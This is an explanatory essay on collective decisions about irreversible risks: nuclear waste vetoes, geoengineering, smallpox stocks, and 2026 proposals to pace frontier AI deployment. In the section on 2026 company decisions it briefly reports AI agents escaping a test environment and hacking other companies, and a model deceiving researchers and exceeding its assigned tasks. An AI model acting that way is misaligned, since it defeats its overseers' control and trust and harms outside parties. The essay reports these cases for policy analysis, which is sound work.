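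Under their other remedy, people keep their opinions but defer in their actions ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Letting only the tallest person decide would be enough to remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism. A majority vote among those able to act is better, because it also limits the effect of any one person's error. But this electorate can be skewed. Some people are unable to act because they thought the step was a bad idea and never developed the means, so the vote leaves out many who would have said no.

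In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. By contrast, Thomas Austin brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many people could have done before him. He expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

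*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on how people behave in such situations, with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants usually acted too often, going ahead when their own information made the step look only slightly worthwhile, even though others might have known more. They were also reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad result, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

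The main objection to conformity is that the historical record seems to favour people who ignored it. Bostrom and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, also makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have deferred so much to authority that some rashness was useful. Society also survived the mistakes of past rebels, so their record is poor evidence about actions it might not survive.

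### Local vetoes over nuclear waste

Vetoes have sometimes stopped projects and sometimes made them possible. A few well-known cases can disprove a sweeping claim, such as the claim that nobody with a veto would ever accept a dangerous facility, but they can't show how often vetoes block good projects or prevent disasters. A complete count would have to include proposals that developers dropped because they expected a refusal, and few of those leave any record.

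Finland, Sweden and the United States have each tried to find a permanent underground site for spent nuclear fuel, which stays dangerous for around 100,000 years.

| Place | Power to object | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storuman, Sweden | Municipal veto that the government can override in exceptional cases | About 71% voted no in 1995 | The waste company left |
| Malå, Sweden | The same | 54% voted no in 1997 | The waste company left |
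| Eurajoki, Finland | Absolute municipal veto | The council voted yes, 20 to 7, in 2000 | Operating licence in 2026 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | The same as in Storuman | The council voted yes, 38 to 7, in 2020 | Construction began in 2025 |
| Nevada, United States | State veto that Congress can override | The governor objected in 2002 | Congress overrode the objection, but there is still no repository |

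Eurajoki already had two reactors. In a 1999 survey, about 60% of its residents said they would accept the repository if the authorities judged it safe. They had a veto, but they deferred to experts on the size of the risk. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the Finnish regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that construction had begun 22 years earlier. The operator still can't bury any fuel until the regulator approves its final tests, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026).

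Östhammar also had reactors, and surveys for the waste company found around 80% of its residents in favour. Experts were less united there. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised against approval until the company had better evidence that its copper canisters would resist corrosion, while the radiation safety authority supported the plan. The council approved it two years later. Money probably mattered less than one might expect, because under a 2009 deal the nuclear industry promised Östhammar and its rival, Oskarshamn, investments worth up to 2 billion kronor, with three quarters going to whichever of them did *not* get the repository.

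Nevada had no reactors, and in 1987 Congress had made Yucca Mountain the only site under study. The federal government considered the site suitable, but Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, argued that the science was flawed, and the state's experts expected water to corrode the containers. The House of Representatives overrode the objection by 306 to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Congress, and over water rights, and the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. By 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff had concluded that the design would meet the long-term safety rules, but that the government lacked the land and water rights to build it. According to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026), the United States still has no permanent site for about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel.

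Nobody can tell how much having a real veto helped win consent in Eurajoki and Östhammar, because they differed from Nevada, whose veto was overridden, in other ways too. These included their familiarity with nuclear power, their trust in the regulator and how their governments had chosen them. In Sweden, the veto may have helped by redirecting the search. After losing in Storuman and Malå, the company concentrated on places with nuclear plants, or close to one, until it found a host that would agree. Vetoes can therefore steer a local risk towards people who are willing to bear it, but they can't do this for a technology that endangers the whole world, because everyone is exposed wherever it is located.

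### A cancelled balloon flight

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is closer to a global risk. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to launch a balloon from Kiruna in northern Sweden for a project called SCoPEx. They eventually wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust into the stratosphere and measure how it scattered sunlight. The first flight would only test the equipment, without releasing any dust.

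The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Sámi organisations in four countries, and Swedish environmental groups asked the researchers to stop. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that the research would advance a technology whose full use could have catastrophic and irreversible effects and weaken efforts to cut emissions. They didn't claim that the balloon itself was dangerous. The researchers thought that a small experiment would help people learn whether the technology was safe. So the two sides disagreed about whether to judge the flight on its own or as the first stage of a planetary project.

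The Council had no legal veto. The Swedish Space Corporation withdrew from the flight in March 2021, the project's own advisory committee recommended a pause, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without releasing any dust. The lead researcher said he wanted to pursue other work, so the Council's objection may not have been the only cause.

An informal veto restrained a university that had an advisory committee, but it did not stop others. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone's permission, and Mexico announced a ban in response. The amounts were tiny, but the episode fits the unilateralist's curse.

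### Smallpox and the postponed deadline

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and by 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, officially kept the virus. In 1996 the organisation's member states, voting in the World Health Assembly, decided that the laboratories should destroy their stocks in June 1999. In 1999 the Assembly postponed this until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the delay without setting a new date. In 2011 the members put off the question for three years, and in 2014 they failed to agree.

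Supporters of destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus, including many countries that held none, feared an escape and thought the essential research was complete. In 1978, a woman in Birmingham had died after the virus escaped from a laboratory there. The American and Russian governments wanted live virus for developing drugs and vaccines, partly because somebody else might have a secret stock. Both sides could claim to be avoiding an irreversible mistake, since an escape could start an epidemic and destruction would end research on live virus.

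Each postponement kept both choices open. Some of the research succeeded, and the United States approved a smallpox drug in 2018. The virus is not known to have escaped from the official laboratories, but that is weak evidence that the stocks are safe. If the chance of an escape were 1% a year, there would still be a 67% chance of going forty years without one. At 5% a year, the chance would be 13%.

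Destroying the smallpox stocks has become less final. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus at a government site near Washington. Researchers have also synthesised horsepox, a related virus, and somebody could use similar methods to rebuild smallpox from its published genome. A mistaken decision to destroy the stocks would therefore do less harm, but destroying them would also no longer remove the danger.

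The Assembly usually decides by consensus and can't force the two states that keep the virus to comply, so those states effectively hold the veto. Most of the people an escape would endanger live in other countries, whose governments can only vote for another deadline.

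## How decisions to deploy AI are made, and proposals to change them

A company that has built a more capable AI model mostly decides for itself whether to release it. Its staff test the model, compare the results with safety standards that the company wrote, and release it unless they find a reason not to. If the model could cause a global catastrophe, nearly all the potential victims are outside the company and cannot vote on the release or veto it. In 2025 and 2026 several groups, including some of the companies' own leaders, proposed ways to change how these decisions are made.

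### What companies decided in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most capable models and moved resources to safety.

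In the second decision, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed this on 28 September, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

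OpenAI's staff supplied the beliefs about the risk, and OpenAI's bar reflected the company's values. Outsiders can infer little more from the decision than an official can from Ana's ballot. The company may have thought a catastrophe was fairly likely, or it may have thought one very unlikely and set a strict bar. It may also have been worried mainly about annoying its customers. OpenAI also gave up less than it seems, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and was holding back only an improvement on it. It is easier for a company to be careful when it already has a good product on sale. If deployment brings half the benefit and the catastrophe is just as bad, an *L* of 50 becomes 100 and the cut-off falls from 2.0% to 1.0%.

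Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest and has paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security were still unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic, which chose to delay, will therefore also decide when the delay ends.

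Government involvement has been irregular. In April, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. But in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

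The accord of 29 September reflects that preference. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Until it does, a company can go ahead with a release even if an auditor objects.

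The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because several companies can build frontier models and one company's caution protects the public only if the others are also cautious.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025.

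Scientists would estimate the risk and the public would supply the values, as many theorists of expert deference recommend. Either group could block development by withholding its agreement, and nobody could force a decision if the evidence stayed ambiguous.

Lifting the ban would take a large change of opinion. In the 2023 survey, at least half of the AI researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5% or more. If "broad consensus" meant that 90% of scientists put the risk below Ana's and Chen's cut-off of 2.0%, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place. Whoever decided which fields counted as relevant science would have great influence, since machine-learning engineers and people who study catastrophic risks may estimate the risk very differently.

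Supporters can reply that a group should expect to wait a long time before taking a step that could kill everyone. Researchers could also keep studying weaker systems during the ban. But scientists disagree about how much they can learn about superintelligence from weaker systems, so more of that research may not produce a consensus.

Developers would also need to know at what point a ban applies. A company can't be certain how capable a model will be before training it, so an enforceable ban would need a limit below superintelligence, with some margin for error. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when nobody knew where the danger began. A clear limit set too low might restrain rival companies better than an accurate description of superintelligence.

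### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories' single request, as quoted by SmarterX, is for the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which is much less than a ban.

On 29 July, The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI issued statements of support.

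The letter's signatories want somebody to build a brake, but they don't say who should use it or at what level of risk. That may explain why so many people with different beliefs could sign. Ana would want a brake if it had few drawbacks, because a warning could still change her mind. But Chen would want to use it at once, and the letter provides no way to settle that dispute.

The signatures did not commit the companies either. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Employees know more than the public about what happens inside a company, and signing against its commercial interest makes their concern more credible. They also chose to work there, so their views may understate how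 worried other experts are.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei called for a slower pace in September. On 30 November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that careful developers and suitable laws can make the risk very small. Ana, Ben and Chen's estimates, like those in the 2025 Delphi study, may depend on the precautions, so they may need to vote on a technology and a set of rules together.

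His plan has five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
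5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says that the second and fifth parts together come close to a licence to train. The agency's beliefs would then replace the company's. Legislators or the agency would choose the capability thresholds. With thresholds, nobody has to publish a probability of catastrophe, but whoever sets them still has to decide how much risk is worth accepting.

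The government's power over training matters because a model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, when no customer had access to them. A regulator who first saw a model shortly before its release would have been too late to prevent that.

The evaluators resemble bank examiners, who work inside banks and check whether the banks' controls work as described. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because examiners didn't prevent the crisis of 2008 even though they had learned from many earlier bank failures. AI evaluators can't learn in the same way from the failure they would most need to recognise, because nobody has seen it.

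On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would have to show that safeguards were ready before each increase in capability. But Parekh points out that OpenAI specifies no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Without enforcement, the company with the lowest estimate of the risk can leave the agreement at any time.

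#### How much time the wait would buy

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. During those two weeks it won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though staff may use it for work on safety. In the same essay series, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The wait would provide much less than that. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds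 up research, but the reason the effect is small doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, as in Bostrom's example. A delay of 126 days would lower Chen's estimate from 30% to 28.9% and Ben's from 5% to 4.8%, which wouldn't change either vote. At that rate, Chen's estimate would take 26 years to fall to his cut-off. For it to fall that far in two years, researchers would have to remove about three quarters of the remaining risk each year.

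The people who don't want the delay also lose little from it. If a year's delay again reduces the benefits by a tenth, Ana loses about 0.03 and Ben about 0.01 from waiting 126 days, while Chen gains about 0.5 if deployment will follow anyway. A group that adds up its members' expectations should therefore accept the wait, although Chen would still regard the deployment as a terrible mistake.

Some critics want the companies to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow from 90 km/h to about 85. Even six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would add only 84 days.

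Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years. The project favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about facts, namely how quickly safety research will progress and whether China would accept a deal.

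#### The cost of delay and the charge of regulatory capture

Supporters of faster development make a serious argument that earlier AI could save lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 21 million in 126 days. Earlier AI would save only some of these people, since new drugs still need trials and must reach patients. Existing models would also remain available for medical research during a wait. Still, anyone who expects the technology to be safe should count the deaths it would have prevented as a reason not to wait.

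Another objection is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said the same of the November plan. A leading company can benefit from expensive rules that it can afford and new competitors can't. It also benefits if everybody has to slow down while it is ahead.

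Some details of the plan count against the charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups wouldn't have to pay to comply. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied could still be sued. Anthropic is also already bearing some of the burden. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who have already moved.

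The companies could still capture the agency later. It would need people who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies or used to. Their estimates of the risk may be sincere but low, for the same reasons that a panel of builders is unrepresentative.

The plan's prospects are poor for now. Terry (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Parekh notes that a federal bill would still need the president's signature.

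### The rival who does not wait

If only American companies slow down, they may lose their lead. Amodei says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A delay of 126 days would use up a third to two thirds of such a lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

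Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, disagree. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), they compare the race to a *stag hunt*. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag and eat well for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the others go hungry. Everybody prefers the stag, and a hunter takes the hare only for fear that somebody else will. Companies and governments in this position would slow down without being forced to if they were confident that their rivals were slowing down too.

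Whether a race is a stag hunt depends partly on what the racers believe about the danger. Suppose that sharing a slower, safe race is worth 5 to a company, winning a fast race safely is worth 10, and a catastrophe is worth −50. If its rivals are certain to hold back, the company can win by racing alone. This is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 10 − 60*p*.

Racing alone beats the shared slowdown if *p* is below 8.3%. It is worth 9.94 at Ana's estimate of 0.1%, 7 at Ben's 5%, and −8 at Chen's 30%. A company with Chen's belief would prefer to slow down with the others, but one with Ana's belief would race, and proof that its rivals were holding back would only assure it of winning.

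Assurance can therefore end the race among companies and governments that already think the danger is large. The September declarations suggest that some of them do. When Amodei called for a slower pace, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But a company gives up nothing by saying so, and one that intended to race would also have a reason to encourage the others to slow down.

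### Asking citizens

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires both verification and a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators can provide some of the verification, but if the companies choose the evaluators and define the acceptable risks, the reports won't convince a rival, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

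In a randomly selected assembly, ordinary people would make the value judgments after hearing from experts about the risks. Random selection would limit the influence of AI builders and campaigners, who volunteer for such work because they have strong views. The assembly could also represent people in most countries, who bear the risk although neither they nor their governments have any control over a frontier AI company.

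Random selection has its own difficulties. Suppose a 99-member assembly were drawn from a world with equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Chen. Under simple majority, it would almost certainly vote to deploy. If deployment needed 66 votes, the assembly would approve it about 55% of the time, depending on who was drawn. If seats followed population, China would have about four times as many as the United States, which an American government might not accept.

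The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They launched a white paper in July 2026, published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the end of that month, and in September were designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. The assemblies would inform decisions that companies and governments would still make, but communities can start holding them without waiting for a treaty.

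#### What earlier assemblies did

Several public bodies, companies and campaigners have already asked groups of citizens about AI.

| Exercise | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' juries, England, 2019 | Two juries of 18 | Choose between accurate AI systems and less accurate ones that can explain their decisions | Jurors preferred accuracy in medical cases, but valued explanations at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice |
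| People's Panel on AI, United Kingdom, 2023 | 11 | Follow events around the government's AI Safety Summit and give advice | Seven recommendations, including a global AI body with citizens among its members |
| Collective Constitutional AI, United States, 2023 | About 1,000 | Propose and vote on principles for a chatbot | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles, about half of which overlapped with its own |
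| Online assembly, Taiwan, 2024 | 447 | Advise on AI and the integrity of online information | Strong support for making platforms verify advertisers, and an anti-fraud law later that year |

The English juries come closest to separating beliefs from values. The organisers told jurors how accurate each system was, and the jurors decided how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. They gave different answers for different uses, which suggests that citizens can make such trade-offs with some care. The American exercise was an online vote without the discussions of a real assembly.

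None of the four groups had to estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. It isn't clear that an assembly could do this well, because the Harvard event suggested that newcomers' estimates may depend on which speakers they hear.

An assembly could avoid part of this problem by deciding only how much risk to accept. It would then need someone else's estimate of *p*, and the choice between experts and superforecasters could still determine the outcome, as it would have with the 2022 tournament forecasts.

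These groups also had no power to bind anyone. Taiwan's assembly had some effect because Tang, then a government minister, wanted its advice and a parliament could turn that advice into law. No parliament could do this for a global assembly. Its members could announce that a company or country had broken a promise to slow down, which would make secret racing harder, but a government willing to race openly could ignore them.

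### Permission for each use

All these proposals would allow or stop a frontier model as a whole. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the development of an AI system into a series of collective decisions. The first is whether anyone should build or use AI for a particular purpose at all. Later ones concern, for example, the training data and the system's objectives.

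Bachmann and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say, including the general public. Because most people aren't specialists, they could deliberate first or let civil society groups and regulators represent them. Each group's preferences might deserve a different weight at each stage, and a democratic council with expert advisers could set the weights. The paper doesn't prescribe a voting rule for authorising a use, so a society could combine this approach with a supermajority rule or with Dong and colleagues' rules for collective consent.

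People who disagree about deploying a technology may agree on some of its uses if they vote on each use separately. Suppose Chen's 30% risk estimate comes almost entirely from using AI to build more powerful AI, and he sees only a 0.01% risk in using it to read medical scans. If reading scans provides a tenth of the technology's total benefit, his cut-off for that use is 0.1/(0.1 + 50), or 0.2%. He would vote yes, and so would Ana and Ben if they also saw very little risk in it. The group could then approve AI for reading scans while it continued to debate the other uses.

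The risk limit has to shrink in proportion to the benefit. An authority that applied Chen's original limit of 2.0% to each of twenty uses could approve them all at an independent risk of 1% each, for a combined risk of 18%. If each use supplied a twentieth of the total benefit, Chen's limit for each should be 0.1%.

This approach suits dangers that come from a particular use, such as unfair screening of job applicants. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, because a company has to train the model before anyone can use it for a particular task, such as reading scans, and the model may already be dangerous by then. If the company then publishes the model for anyone to download, people can run it for purposes that nobody approved.

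### Ana, Ben and Chen under the proposals

The table assumes that the three are the whole society and its only experts. For rules that need an average of their values, the limit is 2.65%, the cut-off given by their average *L*.

| Rule | Whose beliefs and values count | Default, and who can block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs a company and decides alone | Each company's own | Deploy; nobody can block the others | Ana deploys |
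| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists' beliefs, the public's values | Wait; either group can block | Wait, because 0.1%, 5% and 30% are not a consensus |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not specified | Unchanged until someone uses the new tools | No verdict |
| Amodei's plan | The agency's beliefs, within limits set by law | Deploy if the agency finds the safeguards adequate; the agency can block | Blocked at the average estimate of 11.7%, allowed at Ana's 0.1% |
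| Global assembly with a majority vote | Its members', after hearing experts | Wait for the vote; a majority can block | Deploy, two to one, unless the experts change Ben's mind |
| Citizens' Track | The citizens' as advice, the decision-maker's in the end | Unchanged; citizens can't block | Advice to deploy, two to one |
| Permission for each use | Everyone affected | No use without approval; depends on the voting rule | Uses that all three accept go ahead |

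The result under Amodei's plan depends heavily on who runs the agency and what the law requires of that person. Ana and Ben would not want Chen in charge, and Chen and Ben might not want Ana. If they chose by majority vote, Ben would be the natural compromise, and if free to follow his own values, he would allow deployment at his estimate of 5%. But if the law set the limit at 2.65%, he would have to block a deployment he would have voted for.
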